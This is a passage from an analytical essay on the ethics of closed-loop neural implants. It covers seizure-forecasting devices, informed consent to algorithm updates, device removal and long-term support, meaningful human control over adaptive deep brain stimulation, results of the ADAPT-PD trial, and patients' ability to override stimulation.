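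Advice from an implant is also constant. A neurologist may give advice a few times a year, while the NeuroVista display stayed nearby at night and during showers. Patient 6 found this reassuring, but Patient 3 found it unbearable. A drug is also present all the time, but it does not keep reminding its user that she is ill, as a display can.

Mood-altering implants are more like drugs than they first appear. A psychiatrist who prescribes an antidepressant and later asks whether the patient wants to continue is also asking someone whose mind the treatment has changed. But the psychiatrist can notice that the patient no longer seems herself and ask about it. A device that monitored only brain signals would miss most of what a psychiatrist notices in conversation.

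People can leave a doctor, and many can come off a drug gradually under supervision. A patient can switch off an implant, but Richter notes that the surgery is not easily reversible. *Patient-centered empirical research on ethically relevant psychosocial and cultural aspects*, a review that covers cochlear, glaucoma and cardiovascular implants, describes how patients depend technically on the implant working properly, and how psychological dependence can intensify this. Technical dependence is common to pacemakers and hearing implants and need not be a problem while the device works and someone maintains it. Psychological dependence is more worrying if the patient can no longer make ordinary decisions without the device.

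Researchers could measure whether this happens with seizure forecasts by asking patients to estimate their own risk each morning before seeing the forecast, then comparing the estimates with recorded seizures over a year. If the estimates became less accurate than those of similar patients who received no forecasts, that would give some direct support to Gilbert's claim that reliance makes people overlook other signs. If they became more accurate, patients would be learning about their own condition from the device, and some might eventually need it less.

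## Informed consent to a device that changes

A patient consents to an implant before surgery, but its software may change many times afterwards. In *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano imagine a patient who is walking again eighteen months after receiving adaptive DBS. The algorithm has had two updates since the operation and is no longer the version described on the consent form.

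Such changes complicate all five elements of consent: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation.

A patient's capacity to consent can change after surgery. Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018) point out in *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* that most of the disorders doctors have treated with deep brain stimulation can affect memory, attention and planning. A patient with an updatable device faces new decisions for years after surgery, while her disease may be making it harder for her to decide. A clinician therefore has to assess her capacity before the operation and again before a major change to the device. If she answers through a speech decoder, the clinician also has to check that the answer is hers.

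### What clinicians should disclose

American courts use three standards for how much a surgeon must disclose. The Congress of Neurological Surgeons' *Advanced Neurotechnology and Informed Consent in Neurosurgery* reports that more than half of the country uses the physician standard, which is based on what a reasonable physician would tell the patient. The other standards are based on what a reasonable person would want to know and what the particular patient needs to understand. As long as few surgeons discuss algorithms, the physician standard may not require surgeons to mention them.

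The standard based on the particular patient is the most demanding, because people care about different things. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) mentions a patient who had an implant for tremor but chose not to switch it on, for fear of repeated operations to replace the battery. A surgeon who discussed only tremor would have left out what mattered most to that patient.

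Any patient should know that an algorithm is part of her treatment and what it can do without anyone's approval. She also needs to know its error rates in terms she can use. A neurologist could tell the patient in the earlier example that her warning will be on for an average of six hours a day, that about three of her four monthly seizures will come during a warning, and that one will come without a warning every five or six weeks. The device may also never give her a warning, as happened to three people in the NeuroVista trial.

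The patient should know who or what can change the algorithm. Her neurologist or an engineer at the manufacturer may be able to change it, or the software may update itself, as with the speech decoder that retrains on sentences its user has marked as correct. She also needs to know whether she can refuse a change and whether anyone can restore the old version.

Recordings may also reveal more as software improves. Tavallaii and colleagues warn that a manufacturer may reanalyse stored signals years later with more powerful models. Nobody can tell a patient today what such a model will infer from her recordings in 2030. She can still decide who may keep them, for what purposes and for how long. Of the 66 studies that Haag and colleagues reviewed, 39 described how researchers handled data, but only six specifically addressed patients' privacy.

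Recordings can also contradict what the patient reports. UCSF Decision Lab's *New ethical concerns in responsive neurostimulation* (2020) summarises a seminar at which two epilepsy specialists presented cases from their clinics. Doctors might use data from the RNS System as evidence for or against seizures, including when judging whether a patient can drive. A patient who has noticed no seizures could therefore lose permission to drive because of an implant she hoped would give her more freedom, and doctors should tell her this before surgery.

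Some patients at the same clinics wrongly compared the recordings to mind reading and the stimulation to mind control. *New Ethical and Clinical Challenges in "Closed-Loop" Neuromodulation* (2021), a paper based on cases from one centre, also lists patients' worries about what the device can do, and dilemmas over who owns the data and who may see it. Neither source reports how many patients had these worries, but a clinician can easily explain what the device cannot do.

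### Explaining how the model works

There is a good case for telling patients something about how a decoder works. A patient who knows that her stimulator follows beta power can understand why the current might rise when she is not stiff, and can report it. If nobody can explain why a decoder gives its outputs, many patients would want to know that before surgery. A manufacturer that keeps its algorithm secret may also leave other clinics unable to maintain the device.

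However, the surgeon may be unable to explain the model. The Congress of Neurological Surgeons article argues that no single neurosurgeon can master all the engineering in these devices, and that the law should not require surgeons to share every detail. Explaining neural networks could also take time away from facts the patient will act on, such as how often the device's warnings are wrong. Patients can consent to a drug such as lithium without an explanation of how it works.

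These reasons justify leaving out the model's internal numbers, but the patient should still learn which signal the decoder responds to, how many people researchers tested it on, and whether anyone outside the company has checked it. If she wants to know more, she should be able to ask an engineer. The hospital needs the full technical record more than she does, because another team may have to take over her care.

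### Understanding and pressure

Patients often don't take in what they are told, even by a careful clinician. The Congress of Neurological Surgeons article cites interviews in which people about to have DBS reported remembering and understanding little about the procedure, although trained coordinators had followed a standard protocol. In earlier research, participants in experimental DBS trials had difficulty recalling discussions about post-trial care.

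A clinician can check a patient's understanding by asking her to explain in her own words what it means when the warning light is off. Asking again after a few months is worthwhile, because she can then draw on her experience with the device.

Voluntariness is a concern because many candidates have run out of other treatments. Haag and colleagues classed 62 of their 66 studies as testing last-resort interventions in vulnerable groups. Having only one promising option does not make consent involuntary, since people freely accept the only effective treatment for many illnesses. But the pressure increases after surgery if the manufacturer stops supporting old software. A patient who must accept an update or lose her treatment has little choice, so a right to refuse updates is much more useful if the old version stays available.

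### How closed-loop studies report consent

Of the 66 studies Haag and colleagues reviewed, 21 were on stimulators of the vagus nerve in the neck, 20 on DBS, 18 on the RNS System and seven on other systems. Most reported that participants had consented, but only five examined how participants decided, including what information they needed and whether they were able to consent. Only one study included a dedicated assessment of ethical issues.

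Three of those five studies concerned the RNS System. In one, researchers tested candidates' thinking and excluded some whose ability to consent was in doubt. Another reported ten months of discussion about the device and its alternatives before surgery. That gives a patient time to change her mind, but the length of the discussion does not show what she understood at the end.

These figures describe what researchers published, not what they said to patients. A surgeon may have several careful conversations with a patient but report only that the patient gave written consent. Some of the 66 studies also report on the same patients. Even so, other clinics cannot learn how to explain a changing device from papers that leave the explanation out.

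*Patient experiences of resection versus responsive neurostimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy* (Haeusermann, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had brain tissue removed with people who received the RNS System. The researchers recruited 31 participants at one American centre, observed 22 clinic visits and interviewed 18 patients, 11 of whom had the implant. In both groups, patients had reached surgery by indirect routes that did not follow the standard order of treatments, and family members or other caregivers attended most visits and interviews. Such patients may have been making the decision with other people for years before they sign a consent form.

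### Consent to updates

Patients give permission for something specific, so they cannot easily authorise an update that nobody has written yet. The manufacturer might offer the patient in the worked example an update that raises sensitivity from 80% to 95% but also raises the time in warning from 25% to 50%.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures without a warning | One every five or six weeks | One every five months |
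| Hours of warning a month | 180 | 360 |
| Hours of warning per seizure caught | 56 | 95 |
| Sensitivity minus time in warning | 55 points | 45 points |
| Relative risk | 12 | 19 |

The update does better on relative risk but worse on improvement over chance, so the company and a critic could honestly disagree about whether it is an improvement. For each additional seizure it catches, the updated device shows a warning for 300 more hours. A patient who swims only when the light is off would cut her risk per hour in the water by more than 60%, but a patient who stays at home whenever the light is red would spend half her time there.

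**One broad consent at surgery** covers all future updates without delaying them. It suits repairs that hardly anyone would refuse, such as closing a security hole. But a patient who agreed to "improvements in performance" did not learn that her light might be on half the time. She authorised this update only if it is an improvement for her, which she alone can judge.

**Renewed consent for each material change** would give her the choice. *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* proposes asking participants for consent again when developers update, retrain or replace a model in ways that meaningfully change its risks, decisions or use of data. Researchers would also have to tell participants if monitoring showed the model worked less well for their demographic group, so they could decide whether to stay in the trial.

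Doubling the time in warning is clearly a material change, but smaller changes are harder to classify. Eight updates that each added three percentage points would also nearly double it, though none would look important alone. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the one the patient last agreed to, not only with the previous one. Renewed consent fails for a decoder that retrains itself continually, because nobody can approve every adjustment. Even with occasional updates, a patient who gets too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

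**Standing permissions** are instructions the patient can revise. They resemble dynamic consent, which *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes for studies that use stored tissue and personal data. Participants use an online system to follow how researchers use their material, and can change or withdraw their permission. A patient with an implant could allow security repairs automatically, forbid commercial use of her recordings, and require her neurologist to ask her before any update that would keep the warning on more than 30% of the time.

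This arrangement handles the example best, because the update would prompt a conversation about the change that matters to her. It works only if someone can predict how the update will affect her warnings. The manufacturer could run the new version on her stored recordings and show her what warnings she would have received last month, then let her try it with the option of going back. Refusing an update also carries a risk that tissue donors do not face when they refuse a new study. Her old decoder may drift, so her neurologist would have to keep checking its accuracy.

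### Consent while the stimulator is on

Stimulation can alter the mood or judgement that a patient relies on to decide whether to continue it. Richter discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became permanently manic under DBS, with mania that did not respond to drugs. His doctors judged him unable to give informed consent while the stimulator was on. Kraemer, a philosopher who wrote about the case, suggests that he may have decided to keep the stimulator on because he felt authentic under stimulation. Richter calls this speculative because it is Kraemer's interpretation and not based on anything the patient said.

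Asking a patient with the stimulator off is not neutral either, because her symptoms return and she may agree to anything that would end them. Switching it off can also be dangerous. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* describes a few people with Parkinson's disease who nearly died after their DBS systems were removed. Their symptoms became severe, and their bodies could no longer regulate heart rate and blood pressure.

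If the device can be switched off safely, getting the same answer from the patient with it on and off is good evidence of a settled wish. If the answers differ, the clinician has to find out in which state, if either, the patient can understand the consequences and reason about them. A closed-loop device makes this harder because its current varies, perhaps in response to anxiety about the decision. The clinician could hold the current steady during the conversation, then repeat the conversation on another day with the current at a different level.

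A patient may also want stimulation for a reason her doctors did not have in mind. The same review describes a woman whose stimulator did not relieve her obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her much happier, and who asked for it to continue. Being happier does not show that she lacked the capacity to weigh the choice. Her doctors had to decide separately whether happiness was enough of a benefit to justify the treatment.

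Mood can also get worse. Haag and colleagues report that 9.8% of participants in one long-term study of the RNS System had suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour or a related event, most of them with a history of depression. In a controlled trial, such events were not significantly more common with active than with sham stimulation. A clinician can tell the patient that nobody has shown that stimulation causes these events, and still arrange regular checks and agree with her on whom to call.

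Some ethicists propose that patients write instructions for a time when their judgement may fail. Such instructions are called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. A patient might write before surgery, "If I become manic and refuse to let you lower the current, lower it for two weeks and ask me again."

*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* explains that these contracts are usually meant to apply even if the patient resists and is legally competent at the time. The main objection is that a clinician would then overrule a competent patient because of something she wrote earlier, perhaps before she knew what stimulation was like.

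*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* avoids this by letting clinicians enforce the instructions only if the patient is assessed as lacking capacity. The instructions can help the assessor by describing how she behaves when her judgement starts to fail. The capacity requirement protects competent patients but helps less in early mania, when the assessor may be unsure. For an implant, the instructions are easier to defend if they cover only steps that clinicians can undo, such as lowering the current. They would be a poor basis for removing the device.

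### The end of NeuroVista

*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* follows two participants in the NeuroVista trial. Rita Leggett had had epilepsy since birth and received the implant in November 2010, aged 49. When the red light came on, she took medication early enough for it to work, and she reported having no seizures as a result. According to the article, the device was remarkably effective for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial, and she was one of them.

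In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money. The company had spent 70 million dollars and could not find enough new investors. She kept the implant for as long as possible, but nobody would be there to help if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected. Surgeons therefore took it out. She received no counselling after the trial. When Gilbert contacted her two years later, she was eager to talk because no one else had asked. In January 2020 she still cried when a journalist asked about the device.

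Hannah Galvin joined the trial at 22 and hated the device almost at once. Its light flashed constantly because the device was correctly detecting up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She became depressed again, and when she complained, she felt that nobody at the company took her seriously. She was enormously relieved to have the device removed.

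Galvin's experience resembles Patient 3's and suggests that a light can be on nearly all the time without being faulty. Doctors could not have told her about seizures they had not detected, but they can warn future patients that an implant may show their illness to be worse than they thought. Galvin told a journalist during the trial that her life was fine, and later said, "I was too young to tell the truth." The right to leave a trial is of little use to someone who cannot say she is unhappy in it, so participants need someone outside the research team to ask whether they are unhappy.

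### Withdrawal and removal

Zhao and Lin (2026) argue in *Consent in flux* that if a patient agrees before surgery to have her device removed later, that agreement may lose its authority once she has lived with the device. They distinguish whether her consent was valid when she signed from whether it still has force years later. They argue that the earlier agreement may no longer settle the matter if she could not have known what living with the device would be like, if the device has since changed her preferences, values or identity, and if removing it would harm her in a way she could not have fully appreciated.

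They accept that illness, childbirth and many treatments also change people. They think an implant is different when it connects directly to the brain, the patient depends on it to act, and she experiences it as part of herself. Their example is "Patient R", who lost a seizure-prediction implant and described it as a part of her that could never be replaced.

Much of their conclusion follows without any claim about identity. Removal is a separate operation, and a patient with capacity can refuse it even if she agreed to it years before. She does not have to show that the device has become part of her; she can refuse even if she merely finds it useful. Identity and dependence matter more to what other people owe her afterwards, because her refusal leaves the implant in place but does not oblige anyone to supply batteries or software.

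Zhao and Lin also propose asking patients for consent again at set points after surgery, continuing ethical review for people with implants, and treating withdrawal from research and consent to removal as separate decisions. This last proposal is especially useful because "withdrawal" can mean different things. One patient may want to stop sharing recordings but keep the warnings, another may want to stop stimulation but avoid more brain surgery, and a third may want all the hardware out. A consent form should let patients make these choices separately.

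"Explantation" is just as vague. Of the 100 publications in the explantation review, only three defined it, and in 44 it could also mean a repair, a new battery or a replacement. Patients should know which parts surgeons would take out and which events would lead doctors to recommend removal. Medical complications were a reason for partial or complete removal in 83% of the publications, and infection was the most common complication. Some ethicists use the term "forced explantation" when patients feel unable to influence a recommendation to remove the device.

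### Who pays for removal and continued access

A right to have an implant removed is less useful to a patient who cannot afford the operation. *Proceedings of the Sixth Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, from 2019, reports that most trials had plans to remove devices that failed or did harm, but generally did not cover the cost. *The ethics of explantation* criticises a group of clinicians and ethicists who argue that researchers should not have to pay for removal if paying would make their research unsustainable. It objects that participants' basic rights would then depend on a project's finances.

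The objection is sound, because removal is a foreseeable cost and researchers can set money aside before the first operation. If each removal cost 100,000 dollars, removing 15 devices would have cost about 2% of what NeuroVista spent. Decades of support are much harder to fund, because nobody knows how long patients will live or which parts will fail.

Patients who benefit can still lose access. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* explains that American ethics boards may approve a trial without a plan for care afterwards, funders may not pay, and researchers may fail to reach an agreement with the manufacturer. Health insurers can refuse to maintain a device that has helped a patient because they consider its use experimental. Patients with approved devices can face similar problems. Tavallaii and colleagues cite the Argus II retinal implant, whose recipients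 lost support when its maker ended the programme, and spinal cord stimulators made by Nuvectra, a company that collapsed in 2019.

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) counts the loss of functions that patients may depend on as part of the safety record, and proposes following patients from before surgery until use of the device ends. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neural prostheses.

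The Declaration of Sydney, from February 2026, is an ethical code on AI for neurosurgeons, with 15 articles and more than 100 signatories. In *Sydney Declaration promises safeguards as AI reshapes frontiers of neurosurgery*, Di Ieva (2026) lists human oversight, data rights, monitoring after deployment and responsible governance of brain-computer interfaces among its principles. Tavallaii and colleagues, who all served on the declaration's task force, say it requires surgeons to ask who will hold the maintenance contract in 2035. Neither Di Ieva nor Tavallaii and colleagues name anyone who must pay for that contract.

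Until someone has that duty, a surgeon can at least tell a patient how long the manufacturer guarantees parts and software, who would pay for removal, and whether another clinic could take over. The patient should also know if the only guarantee comes from a company that may run out of money and be unable to maintain the implant.

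## Human control over an implant that acts by itself

A patient who consents to a closed-loop device allows it to change her stimulation without her approving each change. People can still control the device in three other ways: setting limits in advance, overriding or stopping it, and changing its algorithm.

| Power | RNS System | Medtronic's adaptive DBS |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Nobody | Nobody |
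| Setting limits in advance | The physician sets the detector and the current | The clinician sets the lowest and highest current; the patient can adjust stimulation within the clinician's limits |
| Overriding or stopping | The patient, with a magnet; the physician | The patient, with an app; the clinician |
| Changing the algorithm | The manufacturer writes it; the physician chooses the detection tool and its settings | The manufacturer writes it; the clinician chooses the mode and its settings |

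A patient with the RNS System can control it only with the magnet, which suspends stimulation for as long as she holds it over the stimulator. A patient with adaptive DBS has more control. According to the *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the FDA's review of Medtronic's system, patients can pause the adaptive mode, and stimulation then continues at a fixed level that the clinician has programmed.

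A patient can use these powers only if she can work the controls. The FDA advises against implanting the system in anyone who cannot operate the patient controller and has nobody to help. If a patient's husband operates it for her, she has to persuade him to pause the system.

The manufacturer's power is easy to overlook because patients rarely see anyone use it. Medtronic built the adaptive feature into its Percept stimulators and left it disabled until regulators approved it. The first Percept model was on sale in both Japan and the United States by mid-2020, but the feature became available to Japanese patients in 2020 and to Americans only in 2025. Once it was approved, a clinician with new software on a tablet could enable it in stimulators already implanted, without surgery.

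### Why nobody approves each action

Adaptive DBS with a single threshold detects a change in the signal and finishes adjusting the current in less than a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and much longer to decide whether the current should change.

If a patient took five seconds to approve each of the RNS System's 600 to 2,000 daily bursts of stimulation, she would spend between 50 minutes and nearly three hours a day on approvals, and she couldn't approve any while asleep. She would probably soon start approving them without thinking.

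Adaptive DBS is much slower with two thresholds. By default, it takes two and a half minutes to raise the current and five to lower it, so a patient could in principle approve each change. Engineers automate this mode because constant requests would be a nuisance, but they could still have the device prompt the patient about rare events, such as a whole day at the highest permitted current.

### Limits, fallback settings and logs

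When no one approves each action, people control the implant mainly through what they decide beforehand and check afterwards. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* describes how clinicians set the limits for the slower mode. The clinician finds the highest safe current that controls the patient's symptoms with few side effects while she is off her medication, and the lowest current that still controls them while she is on it. The clinician then measures the brain signal at each current, with the patient off medication again, to set the two thresholds.

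Suppose the limits on the current are 2.0 and 2.9 milliamperes, and the signal averages 1.8 microvolts at the lower current and 1.1 microvolts at the higher one. Those two averages become the thresholds, and the current stays between 2.0 and 2.9 milliamperes however the signal changes.

These limits still protect the patient when the decoder is wrong. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, reports that electrical artefacts sometimes made the device adjust stimulation wrongly. For the patient in the example, the worst such error would hold the current at 2.9, which she has already tolerated in the clinic without medication. With a full dose of her drugs, however, the same current might cause involuntary movements, so the clinician also has to test the settings after she has taken her tablets.

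The lower limit matters too. Earlier studies let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them patients' symptoms sometimes returned.

The limits a clinician sets matter more than the range the software allows. *Programming Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in the Clinic* (Herrington, Beudel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software accepts limits of up to 25.5 milliamperes, while average currents in the trial of the system were 2.3 to 2.5 milliamperes. A typing error could therefore leave a patient with almost no effective upper limit, unless another check caught it.

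Marks, Piper and colleagues recommend in *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems* that every closed-loop device have a fallback mode, with stated conditions for entering and leaving automatic control. For example, the device might adapt only while its battery is above a certain charge. Two of the seven authors hold founding shares in a company whose subsidiary makes an experimental brain stimulator, but their advice would put more demands on such companies.

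A fallback is useful only if it treats the patient adequately. Patients in the trial returned to fixed settings that had already worked for them. A future patient who starts adaptive stimulation soon after surgery may have no such settings, and a long-term user's fixed settings may be out of date because her disease has progressed.

Marks and colleagues also want devices to log every change of state. The version of Percept in the trial stored ten-minute averages of the signal for up to 60 days. In the faster mode, one average could cover hundreds of changes in current. A neurologist could see that the signal was high all afternoon but could not work out why the current rose at 3:02. If the patient came to the clinic every six months, four months of data would be missing unless someone had downloaded it between visits.

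### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a common proposal was to keep a person "in the loop". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that many came to think this was not enough, because nobody can effectively supervise a system that works far faster than people. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on philosophical work about free will to propose two conditions that would be enough, which they call tracking and tracing.

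A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with the usual engineering idea of control, in which a person's actions directly cause what the machine does. The tracking condition does not require anyone to operate the machine from moment to moment, so it suits implants.

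Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a "proper moral understanding" of it. That person must understand what the system can do and be able to answer for its effects. *Many roads lead to Rome*, a study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes the phrase from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

Suppose a woman with adaptive DBS sings in a choir. A high current relieves her stiffness but slurs her speech, so on choir evenings she prefers to be a little stiff. During a concert, her evening tablet wears off, beta power rises, and the device raises the current. It has responded to one of her reasons, the wish to move easily, but not to her wish to sing clearly, which matters most to her that evening.

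Her neurologist can improve the tracking without changing the algorithm. The neurologist could choose a fixed setting that leaves her voice clear, and she could pause the adaptive mode before she sings. The system made up of her, her neurologist and the device would then respond to her reasons, though the algorithm would still respond only to beta power.

Tracing is easier to satisfy here than with a learned decoder. The neurologist chose the limits and can explain the thresholds, and an engineer at Medtronic can explain how the device filters out artefacts. But the engineer has never met the singer, and the neurologist may not know how the filter works, so if an artefact raises the current during a concert, they would have to work out together what happened.

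One objection is that the account does not specify whose reasons count. The singer wants a clear voice, her neurologist wants to prevent a fall, and her husband wants her to be able to get out of bed at night without his help. No device can follow all three when they conflict. *Many roads lead to Rome* notes that applying the tracking condition requires first deciding which norms and values the system should follow. For a treatment, the patient's reasons should normally take priority, but that priority comes from medical ethics, not from the account.

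The account may also require too little control for the patient. An implant could follow sensible medical reasons and have an engineer who fully understands it, and so be under human control, even though the patient has no way to stop it. Considering the four powers separately reveals this gap because it involves identifying who holds each one.

Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, and it is unclear how much tracking is enough. A threshold device may track symptoms poorly in one patient even if it tracks them closely in most. A clinic can at least compare a patient's symptom diary with her stimulation record to see how often the current rose when she did not need it.

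Devices that learn raise a further difficulty, because even their designers cannot fully predict them. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, would not call a device autonomous if it works like a thermostat, as adaptive DBS roughly does. They ascribe some autonomy to a device whose learning algorithm makes it partly unpredictable, and say it seems to meet their criteria for moral agency. This goes too far, since a roulette wheel is also unpredictable and nobody thinks it is a moral agent. But they rightly note that an engineer still decides how much freedom to build into such a device. An engineer who cannot predict each output can still understand the limits on it and take responsibility for letting the device learn within them.

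### The ADAPT-PD trial

ADAPT-PD tested both modes of Medtronic's system at seven centres in the United States and one each in Canada, the Netherlands and France. The main cohort was 68 people with Parkinson's disease who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Another 17 people had leads that can direct the current to one side.

Patients first spent about 30 days on their usual fixed settings. Clinicians then had up to 60 days to adjust the two adaptive modes. Patients who found both modes acceptable used each for 30 days in random order, without being told which was which. Those who found only one acceptable used that one. Afterwards, patients could continue with adaptive stimulation for about ten months.

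The main outcome was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, the hours when symptoms are under control and involuntary movements do not bother the patient. Patients recorded this good time in a diary every half hour for at least three days. A mode counted as a success for a patient if it gave at most two hours less good time a day than continuous stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that both modes met the goal of success in at least half of the patients. The table combines those results with the FDA's further analyses of the main cohort.

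| Result | Two thresholds (slow) | One threshold (fast) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 40 | 35 |
| Success | 91% | 79% |
| Success, also counting patients who had tried the mode and found it unacceptable | 79% | 64% |
| Average change in good time a day | +1.3 hours | +0.6 hours |

Two hours is a generous margin. A patient who lost an hour and a half would have counted as a success, even though the FDA regards a gain of one hour a day as clinically significant. The margin also changed after the trial had begun. The original was even looser, and the planned statistical test was unreliable because that margin depended on how much patients' results varied. Because the change came late, the FDA treats the results as descriptive, not as a formal test.

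Only 45 of the 68 patients were included in the main comparison. Many of the others had an unsuitable signal, and some left for personal reasons or could not tolerate either mode. When the FDA also counted patients who had tried the fast mode and rejected it, the lower confidence limit for that mode's success fell to 46%, below the trial's goal. The slow mode's limit was 63%.

The average gain of 1.3 hours is promising, but it may not all come from adaptation. The trial randomised patients between the two adaptive modes, not between adaptive and continuous stimulation. Patients knew when they had moved to adaptive stimulation, and clinicians had just spent up to two months adjusting it. Medtronic's overview of the trial, *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, therefore says that the company cannot conclude that adaptive stimulation is superior.

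Herrington and colleagues report how clinicians chose settings for the 68 people from both cohorts who went through adaptive programming. Clinicians set current limits and signal thresholds individually for each patient. The upper and lower limits were on average 0.8 to 0.9 milliamperes apart, about a third of the average current. Clinicians mostly kept the manufacturer's timing settings. The speed at which the current changed stayed at the preset for 65% of patients in the fast mode and 72% in the slow mode.

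Patients helped to judge whether each mode was acceptable, and they could pause adaptive stimulation at any time. During the adjustment phase, 39 of 70 patients had side effects related to stimulation, and 25 paused it in connection with them. During the two-month evaluation, 17 of 60 had such side effects and seven paused. These figures do not cover pauses for other reasons.

After the evaluation, 59 of the 60 patients in the two cohorts chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, 35 in the slow mode and 24 in the fast one. The preference for the slow mode is less clear than these totals suggest, because 12 patients had found only the slow mode acceptable, and five only the fast one. Among those who could choose either, about 23 chose the slow mode and 19 the fast one. In Medtronic's questionnaire for 28 patients who had tried both, 11 preferred the slow mode and 10 the fast one.

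Medtronic says in its overview that 98% of patients preferred adaptive to traditional stimulation. This matches the 44 of 45 people in the main cohort who stayed on adaptive stimulation. However, anyone who returned to continuous stimulation had to leave the trial, which makes staying weaker evidence of preference. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review of obstacles to clinical use, warns that this requirement may have biased the satisfaction results. Four of the 60 participants eventually left because they preferred continuous stimulation, and doctors withdrew two more because they doubted the benefit. In the separate study of eight patients, who also knew which treatment they were receiving, six stayed on adaptive stimulation.

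### How much control patients want

Some critics have claimed that deep brain stimulation (DBS) makes patients lose control of their illness and their lives. *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* notes that most publications on this question contained no data, and describes efforts to test the claim by following patients, starting before surgery.

Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three and six months after it. Patients also rated how much control they felt over their lives and how much they wanted over the stimulator. Their sense of control over their lives rose significantly, while their desire to control the stimulator fell. Neither change was related to how much their movement had improved.

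This is evidence against the idea that patients must operate a device themselves to feel in control of their lives. People may seldom want to adjust a device that works well. But the study had no comparison group, and patients who want to adjust a stimulator less often may still want to be able to turn it off. In the interviews, patients also expressed what the researchers call "nuanced" wishes, which a single point on a scale cannot express.

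People have been more divided about devices that respond to the brain. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of social research, describes a study in which Klein and colleagues asked 15 people who already had ordinary DBS about a future closed-loop device, including one they could control themselves. Some welcomed it and expected to express themselves better. Others were ambivalent or opposed, and some feared that it would distort their sense of self. Participants also worried that other people might hold the device responsible for what they said or did.

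These 15 people were judging a device they had never used, so their answers do not predict how they would feel after six months with one. The ADAPT-PD patients had used their devices, but they had volunteered for the trial, and most of those who disliked adaptive stimulation had left before the final choice. Kellmeyer and colleagues cite interviews in which people with epilepsy said their acceptance of a closed-loop device would depend on how much it disrupted their daily routines. Such patients may prefer a device that acts without alerting them.

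According to NeuroNews International's *Medtronic earns US FDA approval of “world’s first” adaptive DBS system*, Medtronic says that automatic adjustment minimises patients' need to adjust stimulation by hand. This suits patients who found the adjustments a chore but may be a loss for those who liked making them, so clinicians should ask patients how they feel about making adjustments themselves.

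### Letting patients adjust or stop stimulation

Kellmeyer and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had developed criteria for when a patient should be able to override a device and when a device should override a patient. One reason to let the patient override the device is that she may feel a side effect within minutes, while her clinician may not see her for months. She is also entitled to refuse treatment, and an off switch protects her from failures the designers did not foresee.

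However, the patient may mistake the cause of how she feels, or choose a setting that feels good now and harms her later. If she has Parkinson's disease, she can often notice such a mistake quickly because stiffness or tremor returns when the current is too low. With implants that affect mood, the consequences can take longer to appear, and the stimulation may affect how she judges them.

A woman who has recently received DBS for severe depression may switch the device off during the temporary worsening that Crowell and colleagues described, convinced that nothing will ever help. Her hopelessness may be a symptom of the illness, and if she relapses several weeks later, she may not connect the relapse with switching the device off.

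A clinic could lock the switch so that patients with depression cannot turn off their implants. But many of these patients can make their own medical decisions, and a lock would stop them from making this one. It would also prevent a patient from turning off a device that was making her worse. It is better to let the switch work immediately and alert the clinic, so that someone phones her the same day. If she is in danger or lacks capacity, doctors can then respond as they would if she had stopped taking her tablets. Because the alert reports on her behaviour, the clinic should tell her about it before she agrees to the implant.

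A patient who controls his own stimulation may be drawn to elevated mood. The FDA lists euphoria among the possible adverse effects of deep brain stimulation, along with depression and suicidal thoughts. Suppose a man feels more energetic and talkative each time he raises the current, and comes to regard his ordinary mood as illness. Letting him increase the stimulation is more dangerous than letting him stop it, so a clinician can restrict only the increases. The patient could reduce or stop the stimulation whenever he liked, but raise it only in small steps, a week apart, up to a fixed ceiling.

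Doctors already limit prescriptions of drugs that lift mood, and the right to refuse treatment does not give a patient the right to any dose, even if he is a competent adult who chooses to be happier than his doctor thinks normal. The psychiatrist still has to justify the limit by harm or a risk of harm, such as lost sleep, reckless spending or a previous manic episode, since setting it merely because the patient seemed too cheerful would impose the psychiatrist's own taste.

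This arrangement fails if he becomes manic below the ceiling and refuses to lower the current. A closed-loop device could lower the current automatically when it detected mania, but this would go against his present wishes. It would be easier to justify if he had asked for it while well, and if the decoder could distinguish mania from an ordinary good mood. Steinert and Friedrich (2019) argue in *Wired Emotions* that devices that detect and stimulate emotional states raise ethical concerns of their own.

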